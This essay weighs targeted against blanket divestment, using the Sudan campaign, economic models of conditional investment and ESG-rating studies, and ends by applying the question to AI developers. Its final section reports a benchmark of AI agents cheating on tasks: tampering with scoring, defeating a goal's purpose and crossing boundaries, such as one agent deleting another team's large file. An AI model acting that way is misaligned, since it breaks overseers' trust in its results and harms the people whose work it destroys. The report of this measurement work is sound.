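These figures don't show that divestment lowered the share prices. In VOA's *Sudan Divestment Task Force Shows Advantages of Steering Clear of Khartoum*, the Task Force's analyst Nina McMurry said only that divestment might be a factor, and also mentioned the new federal act, political instability, the threat of further sanctions and the recent kidnapping of four oil workers. The campaign had an interest in the result, because it wanted to convince pension funds that they could sell without losing money.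 The one-year gap is also much larger than the five-year gap, and may just reflect a bad year. Investors who avoided PetroChina, the most famous company on the list, would have missed a large gain. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, paid $488 million for its stake, which had risen sevenfold in value by the end of 2006.

### Which companies changed

By January 2009 the Task Force was reporting that some companies had stopped doing business in Sudan, planned to stop, or had significantly changed their behaviour there. Desai gives eight examples: Siemens, Schlumberger, Rolls-Royce, La Mancha, Weir Group, Weatherford, CHC Helicopter and the Indian power company ICSA. Several of the companies that left acknowledged the campaign's influence, while others cited humanitarian, political or moral concerns. A company has reasons to give either answer, since crediting campaigners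 may win their goodwill and denying their influence may discourage the next campaign.

Most of Desai's eight examples are companies that the campaign considered lesser offenders or had not ranked. None of them was among the first five companies in the ranking that Miller published for the Task Force in July 2006, which were ONGC (India's Oil and Natural Gas Company), PetroChina, CNPC Hong Kong, Sinopec and Petronas. Schlumberger, which provides services to oil fields, was sixth. Siemens was third from the bottom, and Miller had put Weir among the companies whose current operations in Sudan were unclear.

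Western companies were also more willing to talk. GAO approached 22 European and Asian companies with ties to Sudan. Nine agreed to an interview, all of them Western, and GAO spoke to eight. Almost all of the eight said that pressure from campaigners and shareholders had directly led them to fund or join humanitarian projects. One helped pay for hospital facilities in the south. Another protested officially to the government after militiamen fired on people living near its project. These are real changes in conduct, though the companies reported them themselves, and none stopped oil money from reaching the army.

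Companies that had left Sudan gave GAO some reasons to doubt that leaving helped. One said the buyer of its stake refused to sign the agreement until a clause making the buyer responsible for the company's humanitarian programmes was removed. The company had also arranged to monitor flights from its airstrip, but could no longer do so once it left. A human rights group alleged that the army had used the airstrip for attacks during the war in the south.

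ONGC, by contrast, had so many shareholders that losing one American pension fund was no threat to it. In 2006 the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, banned future investments in the company. ONGC's finance director replied that it had more than 300 foreign institutional investors and would continue its operations in Sudan.

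Patey (2009), in *Against the Asian tide*, argued that the campaign's method was paradoxical because it tried to put pressure on state-owned companies through the stock market. China and three Asian national oil companies kept Sudan's oil flowing, while reluctant Western investors and a distracted American government gave the campaign little help. Petronas, Malaysia's state-owned oil company, had no publicly traded shares, so investors could refuse to buy only its bonds.

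Patey's argument is compatible with the findings of Ding and colleagues, because investors can sell a stock and its price can fall while a government that owns most of the company carries on as before. But Ding and colleagues also found signs in the targeted companies' annual and social responsibility reports that the campaign had affected their policies and activities in Sudan, which is some evidence against Patey. However, a company can discuss Darfur in its annual report without producing less oil.

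The earlier campaign against the Canadian oil company Talisman had shown what divestment could do to a company that depended on Western shareholders. According to *Widening the Opportunity Structure Framework*, the American teachers' pension fund TIAA-CREF sold its 300,000 Talisman shares four days after a rally in Boston, and most large public investors followed. Talisman's share price fell steadily despite large profits. The company left Sudan in 2003, but by then it also faced a lawsuit in New York, and Congress had considered barring companies like it from American stock exchanges. It is therefore hard to say how much the selling achieved, even in the campaign's best case.

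### PetroChina and its parent company

China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), the largest foreign oil company in Sudan, belonged to the Chinese state and sold no shares of its own. Its subsidiary PetroChina sold shares to the public but did not operate in Sudan, so campaigners had to argue that investors should hold PetroChina responsible for CNPC's actions there.

The arrangement was a response to an earlier protest. In April 1999 CNPC announced that it would sell $10 billion of shares in New York. Human rights groups objected that American money would support atrocities in southern Sudan. CNPC then created PetroChina, which would operate only inside China, kept 90 per cent of it, and offered the remaining 10 per cent to investors. Its bankers at Goldman Sachs promised that none of the proceeds would pay for projects in Sudan.

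Opponents didn't trust the promise because PetroChina had taken on $15 billion of CNPC's debt, some of which came from the Sudanese oil project, so money raised for PetroChina could still help pay for that project. TIAA-CREF and CalPERS refused to buy, and the sale in April 2000 raised only $2.9 billion. These were new shares, so investors who refused to buy them withheld money from the company. The protest probably explains part of the shortfall, but CNPC had also changed what it was selling when it created PetroChina. The later campaign over Darfur mainly asked investors to sell existing shares, so it had no such direct effect.

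Sinopec, another Chinese oil company, dealt with the problem differently. Its parent, Sinopec Group, postponed Sinopec's share sale from April 2000 until later that year and in the meantime sold its Sudanese assets to CNPC, another Chinese state company. According to Miller, Sinopec Group and several of its subsidiaries resumed oil business in Sudan after the share sale or planned to.

In April 2005, Harvard University decided to sell its PetroChina shares after one of its committees concluded that PetroChina was not independent enough of its parent, CNPC, to escape responsibility for what CNPC did. PetroChina's chairman was CNPC's president, and its vice-chairmen and other directors from CNPC were CNPC vice-presidents. Two CNPC vice-presidents were the only members of the PetroChina board's investment and development committee. The Harvard committee also considered reports that the companies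 might merge their operations, which could have made PetroChina a direct owner of oil assets in Sudan.

Soederberg (2008), in *The Marketisation of Social Justice*, reports that after its sale Harvard still held PetroChina and Sinopec indirectly, through an index fund of large Chinese companies. Harvard said that it did not control the fund's holdings and could drop the two companies only by selling its whole stake in the fund. Soederberg replied that Harvard could have asked the manager to run a reweighted version in a separate account, or to set up a new index fund without companies tied to Sudan.

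### The Berkshire vote

Berkshire Hathaway, PetroChina's largest shareholder after CNPC, rejected Harvard's reasoning. It maintained that a subsidiary can't control its parent, so PetroChina had no say over what CNPC did in Sudan. Its *Commentary as to Berkshire’s holdings in PetroChina Company Limited* told people who wanted CNPC to leave Sudan that the Sudanese government would then get CNPC's assets cheaply.

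The Sudan Divestment Task Force's *Response to Berkshire Hathaway’s statement on its holdings in PetroChina Company Limited* described PetroChina and its parent, China National Petroleum Corporation, as closely intertwined. The Task Force asked Berkshire to press PetroChina for change, which is engagement rather than divestment.

Berkshire was right that CNPC controlled PetroChina and not the reverse, but that doesn't settle the question of complicity. CNPC receives 90 per cent of PetroChina's dividends and can spend the money in Sudan. The same people also ran both companies, so a shareholder who complained to PetroChina's chairman was also complaining to CNPC's president. Berkshire's other argument was stronger. The Task Force could hardly dismiss it, because its own director defended La Mancha's decision to stay in Sudan by saying that the government would take over the mine if the company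 left.

At Berkshire's annual meeting on 5 May 2007, Judith Porter, a semi-retired professor, and her husband Gerald proposed that the company sell its PetroChina stake. Shareholders rejected the proposal by 830,598 votes to 15,740, according to Sudan Tribune's *Berkshire shareholders reject PetroChina divestment for Darfur* (2007). Buffett owned about a third of the shares, but he said the margin would have been 25 to 1 even without his votes. Gerald Porter thought the proposal would have shown much more support if people had been counted instead of shares. CalPERS opposed the proposal even though it had banned PetroChina from its own portfolio. A CalPERS spokeswoman said shareholders shouldn't tell Berkshire how to invest.

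After the vote, activists asked Berkshire to use its influence with PetroChina instead. Buffett thought it had none. Berkshire was PetroChina's largest outside shareholder, but when he once told the company that issuing new shares was a "lousy idea", it issued them anyway. He therefore thought he was unlikely to change Chinese policy on Sudan.

Berkshire sold the last of its PetroChina shares in October 2007. Soederberg reports that Buffett said the decision was entirely about price. If the campaign were judged by the number of shares sold while it ran, this sale would look like a large success.

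### Buffett's objection to ranking companies

The day after the vote, Buffett made a broader claim that, if true, would undermine any list of worst offenders. "I don’t know how I would rate Exxon versus Chevron versus BP," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Buffett rebuffs efforts to rate corporate conduct*. He thought it ridiculous to call one major oil company purer than another, because a large company acts on thousands of matters every day. He applied this to every industry, including tobacco, and said he would buy a tobacco company if he expected it to be profitable.

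Timothy Smith, who chaired the Social Investment Forum, an association of ethical investors, replied that social and environmental problems can affect a company's value. That may be true, but it doesn't make companies easier to rank.

The Task Force judged companies by what they did in Sudan, mainly whether they earned money for the government and did little for civilians. It never tried to judge their overall virtue. An investor can establish that CNPC pumps Sudanese oil without deciding whether it is a better company than Exxon.

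Even this narrower question was hard to answer. GAO compared three widely used lists of companies with ties to Sudan, which had 164, 132 and 38 names. Of the more than 250 companies, only 15 were on all three lists. The researchers had used different criteria: one list covered any business tie, while another covered only companies that directly benefited the government or took part in abuses. But the criteria don't fully explain the differences, because the shortest list, which seemed to have the strictest test, included 16 companies that were on neither of the others. Two of the lists also included companies that, according to the third, had left Sudan.

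Part of the trouble was that American law did not specifically require companies to disclose business in Sudan. In June 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, opened a website that directed investors to companies' disclosures about such business. It suspended the site after a month, partly because the information could be out of date. Better disclosure would have made the lists more reliable and avoided some of the difficulty Buffett described.

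Buffett's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premise. If nobody can rank the companies in a harmful industry, an investor could hold them all, as he proposed, or exclude them all. An investor who thinks the business itself is wrong would have good reason to exclude them.

### What happened in Khartoum

There is little sign that divestment changed the Sudanese government's policy. Soederberg found that the government's revenue rose every year after the war in Darfur began, and foreign direct investment in 2006 was nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2004. ABC News reported in *Buffett continues to cut PetroChina stake* that CNPC signed a 20-year oil deal with Sudan in June 2007, a month after the Berkshire vote. McMurry acknowledged in 2008 that the oil industry was still growing and supplied about 90 per cent of the country's export revenue.

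The campaign might still have slowed that growth or made Khartoum more cautious, and no one can observe what would have happened without it. But none of this evidence connects the sale of shares to better treatment of people in Darfur. Real political change came much later. In February 2020, after restricting investments linked to Sudan for more than 13 years, San Francisco's public pension fund, SFERS (2020), relaxed its rules because the United States had lifted most of its sanctions and Sudan was moving towards elections. The fund continued to restrict suppliers of military equipment.

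### Atrocity as an investment risk

Soederberg mainly criticises the campaign for turning a moral and political question into a financial one. Campaigners told investors that companies in Sudan were risky and that selling their shares need not reduce returns. In her view, the campaign put human rights second to profit and reduced a complicated war to a simple conflict between Arabs and Africans that investors could help to end painlessly. She also thinks it channelled political protest into the stock market, where it did little to challenge corporate power.

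The financial argument, that investors should avoid atrocities because they are bad for returns, fails when an atrocity is profitable. PetroChina's share price rose by almost 500 per cent between 2003 and 2008, according to reports that Soederberg cites, so a campaign that relied only on risk would have given its shareholders no reason to sell.

But the campaigners had a legal reason for talking about returns. McMurry explained that public funds shouldn't decide on purely moral grounds but could choose an ethical investment if it was financially equivalent to the alternative. Many fund managers feared lawsuits, and in 2009 two New Hampshire retirement plans sued the state, arguing that its Sudan law conflicted with their duty to their members. The financial argument probably made divestment easier to defend in court, but it doesn't seem to have motivated many managers. Of the 29 in GAO's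 survey who had divested or planned to, only four said that reducing financial risk was a major reason.

The criticism matters to the choice between narrow and broad rules because the Task Force promoted the short list partly to protect returns. A fund can sell two dozen companies and stay well diversified, but this may be harder if it sells hundreds. An investor could therefore prefer the short list because it is convenient, even if other companies also deserved condemnation.

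### What a blanket campaign might have done

Nobody ran a blanket campaign against companies in Sudan that researchers could compare with the targeted one. Illinois came closest, but a federal judge struck down its first law in February 2007, before the deadline for pension funds to sell, and the state didn't give GAO the value or dates of its sales. Ding and colleagues compared stronger and weaker campaigning, but that comparison can't show whether a longer list of companies would have worked better.

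It is therefore impossible to say whether the short list persuaded more investors to sell than a ban on all business in Sudan would have. The short list may have attracted legislators who would have rejected a ban, or lost support from people who wanted to condemn everyone trading with Khartoum. There is also no evidence that exempting seed sellers and clinics spared civilians hardship. Showing this would require knowing how many such companies would have left under a blanket rule and what would have happened to their customers.

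La Mancha's agreement is ambiguous evidence for the same reason. The company may have negotiated because it could get off the list without closing its mine, which would support targeting. But companies also risked losing shareholders under the Illinois law, and some companies might have offered concessions to persuade legislators to change it.

The failure to influence CNPC is very weak evidence about which rule is better, because investors following a blanket rule would also have excluded PetroChina and would have faced the same Chinese state. A blanket rule would have put more pressure on Western makers of consumer goods, who might well have responded, but most of them provided little of the money that Khartoum spent on its army.

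## Whether holding the better companies reduces harm

No campaign has tested both rules on the same companies, so the closest thing to a direct comparison is a mathematical model. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2023) compares an investor who refuses a harmful company's shares whatever the company does with one who buys them if it reforms (conditional investment, or "tilting"). The model also applies to worst-offender lists, because an investor's influence on a company depends on how many more shares the investor will hold if the company behaves well than if it behaves badly. The model does not help an investor who only wants to avoid complicity.

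### Starving a company or rewarding it

Take Birch, the pesticide maker that dumps its waste in the river but is willing to discuss a treatment plant. Events happen in this order:

1. A large investor who wants to reduce harm announces how many Birch shares they will hold if it builds the plant, and how many if it doesn't.
2. Birch's manager decides whether to build the plant.
3. Birch issues new shares to pay for an expansion, and investors trade the old and new shares.
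4. Birch earns its profits and does its damage.

The plant costs money and brings none in, so the manager needs a reason to build it. The plant removes only part of the harm, because Birch will still sell a pesticide that kills bees. The remaining harm grows in proportion to the business, so it rises by a tenth if Birch grows by a tenth.

The other buyers care only about profit and dislike risk. If the large investor buys nothing, they have to hold every share, which they will do only at a lower price. Birch then raises less money from its new shares and expands less. This is the usual argument for exclusion, and Edmans and colleagues deliberately built a model in which it works, unlike in some earlier models.

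If the large investor buys, the share price rises and Birch raises more money from its new shares. A promise to buy only if Birch builds the plant therefore gives the manager a reason to build it, but the extra money also pays for more pesticide.

### The condition in symbols

For conditional investment to beat exclusion, the promise must be large enough to persuade the manager, and the plant must remove more harm than the extra growth adds. The symbols are:

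- c is the cost of the corrective step, and ξ is the fraction of the harm it removes.
- μ is the expected value of the existing business.
- D is the discount that ordinary investors would demand for bearing all the company's risk. (Edmans and colleagues write it as γσ², the investors' aversion to risk times the variance of the company's value.)
- q is the number of new shares for each existing one, and r is what each dollar of new investment returns.
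- z = rq/(1 + q), which is how much an extra dollar on the share price adds to the value of the expansion, per share.
- ω, between 0 and 1, is how much the manager cares about today's share price as opposed to the company's long-run value.

The manager takes the step if the investor promises to hold at least this many extra shares, as a multiple of the existing ones:

extra shares ≥ c(1 + q) / (D[ω + (1 − ω)z])

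If the investor promises exactly that many, conditional investment leaves no more harm than exclusion when

ξ ≥ (1 − ω)c / [(1 − ω)c + (μ/z − D)(ω + z/(1 − z))]

A smaller purchase is enough to meet both conditions when the step is cheap and when the manager cares about today's share price.

### Birch with numbers

Suppose Birch has 1 million shares and will issue another 500,000. Its existing business is worth $100 million, each dollar it invests in the expansion returns $1.50, and ordinary investors would deduct $40 million for bearing all the risk. The plant costs $10 million, and the manager cares only about long-run value. Then z is 0.5, and the investor has to promise to buy 750,000 shares, or half the company. In the table, each $1 million of untreated business counts as one unit of harm.

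| | Exclusion, no plant | Conditional investment, plant built |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $80 | $93.33 |
| Money raised from new shares | $40 million | $46.7 million |
| Business after the expansion, before the cost of the plant | $160 million | $170 million |
| Harm, if the plant removes 30 per cent of it | 160 | 119 |
| Harm, if the plant removes 4 per cent of it | 160 | 163 |

The last two rows could describe the same plant. An investor who thinks the poisoned river accounts for 30 per cent of the harm Birch does should promise to buy, while one who is much more troubled by the bees, and puts the river at 4 per cent, should exclude Birch. The choice changes at 10/170, or about 5.9 per cent. Even an investor who only wants to reduce harm therefore has to decide where the wrong lies before choosing a rule.

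The dividing line is low because exclusion leaves Birch only about 6 per cent smaller than it would otherwise be. Edmans and colleagues assume that the share price stays positive and that the investor never has to promise to buy more than the whole company. Under those assumptions, the dividing line can't be above 20 per cent in any example, so in the basic model any step that removes more than a fifth of the harm makes conditional investment the better rule.

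The promise is very large, though, because the investor has to spend $70 million on shares to get a $10 million plant built. The investor should profit on average, but few investors can buy half a company. If the manager cared equally about today's share price and long-run value, buying a third of the company would be enough.

Suppose a large trader who cares only about profit always buys half of the shares the investor leaves. Under exclusion, Birch would then grow to $180 million instead of $160 million. Edmans and colleagues conclude that such traders strengthen the case for conditional investment, because they weaken exclusion more than they weaken conditional investment. But to get the plant built, the investor would now have to promise to buy all of Birch.

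Edmans and colleagues find that, if the manager cares at least partly about today's share price, raising more money favours exclusion up to a point and conditional investment after that. Exclusion may have more effect on a company that is raising a lot of money, but reform also matters more when a company is about to grow a lot. The switch to conditional investment depends on the corrective step becoming more useful as the company grows, as a cleaner production process does. If the step removes a fixed amount of harm whatever the company's size, raising more money always favours exclusion.

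### Why the investor may break the promise

The example so far assumes that the investor keeps their word. Once Birch has built the plant, however, buying its shares can no longer affect that decision and can only help Birch grow and kill more bees. An investor who cares only about reducing harm will therefore buy no shares. Birch's manager expects this, so Birch doesn't build the plant.

An investor who also wants to make money has a selfish reason to keep the promise, because the ordinary investors' dislike of risk makes the shares cheap. Such an investor will also buy more shares if Birch is cleaner, because each share then does less damage. In the version of the paper from November 2024, Edmans and colleagues (2024) give the number of shares this investor would buy if nothing bound them in advance:

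shares bought = (1 + q)/2 × [1 − k(1 − ξa)], or none if that is negative

Here a is 1 if Birch builds the plant and 0 if it doesn't, and k rises with the investor's concern about harm relative to profit. Birch won't build its original $10 million plant at any value of k. Suppose instead that the plant costs $2 million and removes 30 per cent of the harm, so the manager needs 150,000 extra shares as a reward.

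| Concern about harm | Shares bought if Birch dumps waste | Shares bought if Birch builds the plant | Does Birch build it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (k = 0.2) | 600,000 | 645,000 | No | 176 |
| Moderate (k = 1) | 0 | 225,000 | Yes | 115 |
| Strong (k = 1.5) | 0 | 0 | No | 160 |

The investor with weak concern buys almost as many shares whether or not Birch reforms, so the manager gains little by reforming. The investor with strong concern never buys, so the manager gains nothing. Only the investor with moderate concern gives the manager enough reason to build the plant, so strong concern results in far more harm than moderate concern.

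The paper's emphasis has changed over the years. In the first version, from 2022, Edmans and colleagues argued that tilting may be more effective than blanket exclusion. In 2023 they derived the condition under which it is, and treated broken promises as an extension. In 2024 they moved the investor's wish for profit into the main model. In the latest version, they assume the investor can't commit to future trades, and find that reform happens only when social concern is intermediate.

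The earlier result still holds for investors who can commit, so the question is whether most investors can. The 2024 version gives reasons on both sides. A fund can write conditional investment into its mandate, and Britain's financial regulator has a label for funds that hold "sustainability improvers". A fund that ignored its mandate could lose clients or get into trouble with the regulator. But funds can change their holdings just before they report them. Edmans and colleagues add that a company-wide ban on an industry may be easier to commit to than a promise to reward reform. They suspect some funds exclude industries for that reason, not because exclusion works better.

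The Sudan laws were a commitment of this kind. The statutes themselves exempted any company that took "substantial action", so no fund manager could decide afterwards that oil was still objectionable. However, the exemption only meant that funds didn't have to sell the company's shares, and nobody was required to buy them.

### Why more disclosure can backfire

In the 2023 version, investors who can't observe the corrective step directly have to rely on a rating that is sometimes wrong. The less accurate the rating, the larger the reward must be, because a manager who reforms may get a bad rating anyway. In the original Birch example, the investor has to promise about 470,000 extra shares if the rating is right 90 per cent of the time, and 750,000 if it is right 75 per cent of the time. Below 62.5 per cent, even all of the company's shares aren't enough.

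In the latest version, fuller disclosure can also weaken the manager's reason to reform, whereas the 2023 and 2024 versions present it as plainly good for conditional investment. When everyone can see that Birch is building a plant, they can also see that it is spending $10 million, and the share price falls to reflect the cost. Birch then raises less from its new shares, when the manager had hoped to be rewarded for building the plant.

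A footnote in the 2023 version already noted that this effect causes a jump in the number of shares the investor has to promise. If the rating is almost perfect, the number is about 375,000 when the market can't see the plant itself and 750,000 when it can. Ideally, the investor would see the reform clearly while everyone else remained uncertain about its cost, but that would be hard to arrange.

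Investors who do their own research may know that a badly rated company has reformed, but if they buy it, clients who see only the rating may accuse them of greenwashing and take their money elsewhere. The 2023 version shows that a large enough fear of this can stop investors from doing the research at all. Conditional investors may therefore need clients who will accept some badly rated companies in the portfolio.

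### How much divestment moves the cost of capital

All of this assumes an investor big enough to move the share price. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated that socially conscious investors as a group hardly move it.

Berk and van Binsbergen's formula uses three quantities. The first is the share of all invested money that avoids the targeted companies, which they put at under 2 per cent of American stock market wealth. The second is the proportion of companies that money avoids, about a quarter. The third is how closely the returns of targeted and other companies move together, and they found a very high correlation. When returns move together closely, other investors can swap one group of shares for the other at little risk, so they need only a tiny discount to do so.

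The result is a rise of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, in the cost of capital. A company whose shareholders expected a return of 8 per cent would now have to offer 8.0044 per cent. On $1 billion of capital that comes to $44,000 a year, which wouldn't stop an oil company from drilling a well. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investors would need over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect.

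The estimate depends heavily on how much money counts as socially conscious. Berk said in an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* that using the much higher total from a trade group for ethical investors raises the effect to 8 basis points. That would be $800,000 a year on $1 billion, which he still considered too small to matter.

Berk and van Binsbergen also checked the prediction against market data for companies whose rating changes moved them into or out of the FTSE USA 4 Good index, which the world's largest social index fund tracks. Share prices and the cost of capital barely moved. Edmans and colleagues object that this tests the effect of funds buying well-rated companies, whereas exclusion means refusing to hold bad ones. They prefer a study by Zerbib, which found that exclusion raises the return on shunned shares by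 2.79 percentage points a year, more than 600 times the estimate of 0.44 basis points.

The two figures are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong as a guide to divestment in general. The higher one may include other reasons for investors to demand more from shunned companies, such as the risk of lawsuits. There is better evidence that withholding loans has an effect. Edmans and colleagues cite a study by Green and Vallée, which found that when banks adopted divestment policies, the coal companies they lent to shrank, because other lenders replaced only part of the lost lending.

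The boycott of South Africa is the best-known historical test. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. The economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and C. Paul Wazzan found that political pressure had no discernible effect on the share prices of American companies with South African operations. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* reports that they found no discernible effect on South Africa's own financial markets either. Their explanation was that shares and operations had mostly moved to "more indifferent investors and countries".

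This campaign was broad and had strong public support, so its failure to move prices is a serious problem for the argument that divestment works by raising companies' cost of capital. The campaign may still have succeeded politically, since Congress and foreign governments could respond to the protests whatever happened to share prices. The study of four Sudan-linked stocks did find an effect on prices, but its sample was much smaller.

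A lower share price may even benefit some managers. Edmans and colleagues describe a model by Davies and Van Wesep in which a company pays its manager a fixed dollar amount in shares. A manager due $1 million of shares gets 10,000 at $100 each, but 12,500 if divestment lowers the price to $80. If the business does as well as before, the extra shares increase the manager's pay.

These small estimates weaken the case for both rules. If refusing to buy a company's shares hardly lowers their price, buying them hardly raises it, so a promise to buy is a weak reward. By Berk and van Binsbergen's method, excluding a few companies also has less effect than excluding many, because other investors can more easily absorb the shares. But an investor who holds shares in the better companies can still vote, and Berk and van Binsbergen recommend voting or funding worthwhile projects that ordinary investors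 would reject because the projects lose money.

### What customers do

The model has only one company. In reality, if Birch shrinks, its customers may buy from Alder. Hartzmark and Shue have studied this effect for greenhouse gases, and The Evidence-Based Investor explains their reasoning with the example of cement. When one cement maker's costs rise, builders switch to a competitor, and emissions fall if the competitor is cleaner. But when every cement maker's costs rise, builders buy nearly as much cement as before, because products from other industries can't replace it. Hartzmark and Shue conclude that moving money between companies within an industry is more likely to cut emissions than moving it between industries.

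This is a good argument for targeted divestment when companies sell the same product but some make it more cleanly than others. It doesn't apply to cigarettes, because switching brands doesn't make a smoker healthier. The argument also depends on investors raising the dirtier company's costs enough for customers to notice.

According to the 2023 version of *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Hartzmark and Shue also found that responsible funds hold more of a company that has cut its emissions by a large percentage, however many tonnes that is. A power company that emits 10 million tonnes a year and cuts 5 per cent saves 500,000 tonnes. A software company that emits 10,000 tonnes and cuts half saves only 5,000, but it looks better to these funds because its percentage cut is ten times as large. Conditional investment would do more good if investors counted tonnes, which would often mean holding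 companies that most ethical funds avoid.

### When ratings reward promises

Most investors buy ESG ratings instead of inspecting companies themselves, so conditional investment in practice often rewards companies for whatever raises their rating. Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, studied what raises ratings, using data on 9,130 listed companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022. They gave each company two scores relative to others in its industry. The aspiration score covers a company's reports, policies, procedures and targets. The performance score covers controversies and results such as emissions and injuries.

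At four large rating agencies, companies with an aspiration score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) had ratings 0.19 to 0.55 standard deviations higher, depending on the agency. Better performance either made no difference or went with slightly lower ratings. A company could raise its rating more by announcing a carbon dioxide target than by meeting it. Having policies and targets on carbon dioxide went with ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale. Lower emissions had no significant effect at three agencies, and at the fourth a 1 per cent cut went with a rating 0.00021 points higher.

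Investors follow the ratings. Bams and van der Kroft found that investors who had signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment raised their holdings in a company by 4.5 per cent when its aspirations rose by one standard deviation, but didn't respond to its performance. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings* isolates the effect of the rating itself by using rating changes that had nothing to do with the companies' conduct. It finds that ESG funds became more likely to pick a company whose rating had gone up.

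Whether this matters depends on whether companies keep their promises. Bams and van der Kroft have changed their minds about that. In an earlier version of the same paper (2022), they found that companies had still not kept their promises up to 15 years later. A portfolio of the best-rated tenth of companies in each industry had 217 per cent more controversies and 40 per cent higher emissions than the market. They called the ratings inflated and concluded that investors who relied on them were doing harm.

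The 2026 version covers more companies and finds that higher aspirations do predict better performance later, especially on subjects that investors watch closely. Companies carry out their green investment plans about three times as fast as they meet their emissions targets. Bams and van der Kroft now describe many highly rated companies as being in transition, and think investing in them helps.

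Their evidence is that companies in transition did better after responsible investors bought in. When these investors' ownership was about 12.5 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), a company's cost of equity was later 27.3 basis points lower, against an average of 721.5 basis points. The companies also obtained 15.6 per cent more patents overall and 7.1 per cent more for technology that limits climate change. Neither companies that were already sustainable nor those making no effort showed such gains.

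This evidence is encouraging, but weaker than it looks. Bams and van der Kroft acknowledge that responsible investors don't choose companies at random. They partly address this by using earlier ownership to predict the later cost of equity, but investors may still have picked companies whose prospects were improving anyway. One of their three measures of that cost showed no significant change. Their definition of a company in transition is also so broad that it includes 74 per cent of the sample.

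The figure of 27.3 basis points is also hard to reconcile with Berk and van Binsbergen's 0.44 basis points. Part of the gap arises because Bams and van der Kroft measure a larger amount of responsible money. But their 12.5 per cent is only about six times Berk and van Binsbergen's 2 per cent, and six times 0.44 is under 3 basis points. Selection probably explains some of the rest.

The two versions still agree that the ratings mostly measure aspirations, so an investor who uses them for conditional investment is relying on companies to keep their word. The 2022 version compared German and Austrian companies, which a European directive required to report more about sustainability, with Swiss companies, which it didn't cover. The extra reporting raised ratings and lowered the cost of capital by about 90 basis points, even though the directive required no improvement in conduct. Rating AI companies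 on their safety policies could likewise reward them for publishing more without behaving better.

### When targeting should beat exclusion

Investors need a corrective step they can observe. A closed mine or a working treatment plant is easier to check than a human rights policy. La Mancha's agreement on Sudan met this need fairly well by having an independent third party verify its humanitarian contribution.

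The reward also has to cover the cost of the step. For a company with $10 billion of equity, a change of 0.44 basis points is worth $440,000 a year, which might pay for a better report. A change of 27.3 basis points is worth $27 million a year, which might pay for repairs to leaking pipelines. Neither would persuade an oil company to stop selling oil. Investors can offer a smaller reward if they choose cheap steps that do a lot of good, or if they add votes and public pressure.

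Reform must remove much of the harm the investor cares about. Edmans and colleagues think exclusion may suit controversial weapons, where companies can do little to reduce the harm, and conditional investment may suit fossil fuels, where companies can develop clean energy. Conditional investment in fossil fuels is doubtful if the company adds wind farms but keeps drilling. A step that cuts the harm from each barrel, such as stopping methane leaks, fits the model better, although most of the damage comes from burning the oil.

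Finally, the company has to believe that investors will hold its shares after it reforms. A campaign that calls the whole industry evil will struggle to convince it of this, because the campaign's supporters will want to sell anyway. A published rule with a fixed test is more believable, especially if the investor has already readmitted other companies under it. Lenders can go further and write the corrective step into the terms of a loan or bond, if they know in advance what to ask for.

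Different investors can follow different rules. *Are Socially Responsible Funds Viable?* (Dasgupta, Jenter and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which funds that exclude dirty companies make it profitable for other funds to buy those companies and clean them up. Exclusion would then help reform indirectly, as long as some buyers want reform and not just cheap shares.

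## The case for distinguishing AI companies by safety practice

Frontier developers sell much the same product, so an investor who wants to keep shares in some and divest from others has to show that they make it in importantly different ways. Suppose two companies train equally powerful models. One tests for dangerous abilities before release, lets outsiders repeat the tests, gives someone the power to stop a launch and reports accidents promptly. The other does none of this, but it could start tomorrow and go on selling the same models. On this view, the wrong lies in how a company operates, as it does with Alder's untreated waste, and investors should divest from the worst offenders.

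The argument fails if outsiders can't see the differences, or if the differences don't show in how the models behave. Investors who hope to reduce harm also need the worse companies to respond to pressure.

### How often the models cheat

The newest evidence about behaviour comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, and publishes results for each model. One of the 17 tests measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work.

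According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

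| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps may mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 ranges from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

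The results rank individual models, but investors buy shares in companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so Google would rank just behind Anthropic if judged by Neon but below xAI if judged by Flash. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 also did worse than Neon. Investors worried about catastrophic accidents should probably look at each company's most capable model, because a failure there could do the most damage. If they are more worried about everyday harm, they should give more weight to the models that most people use.

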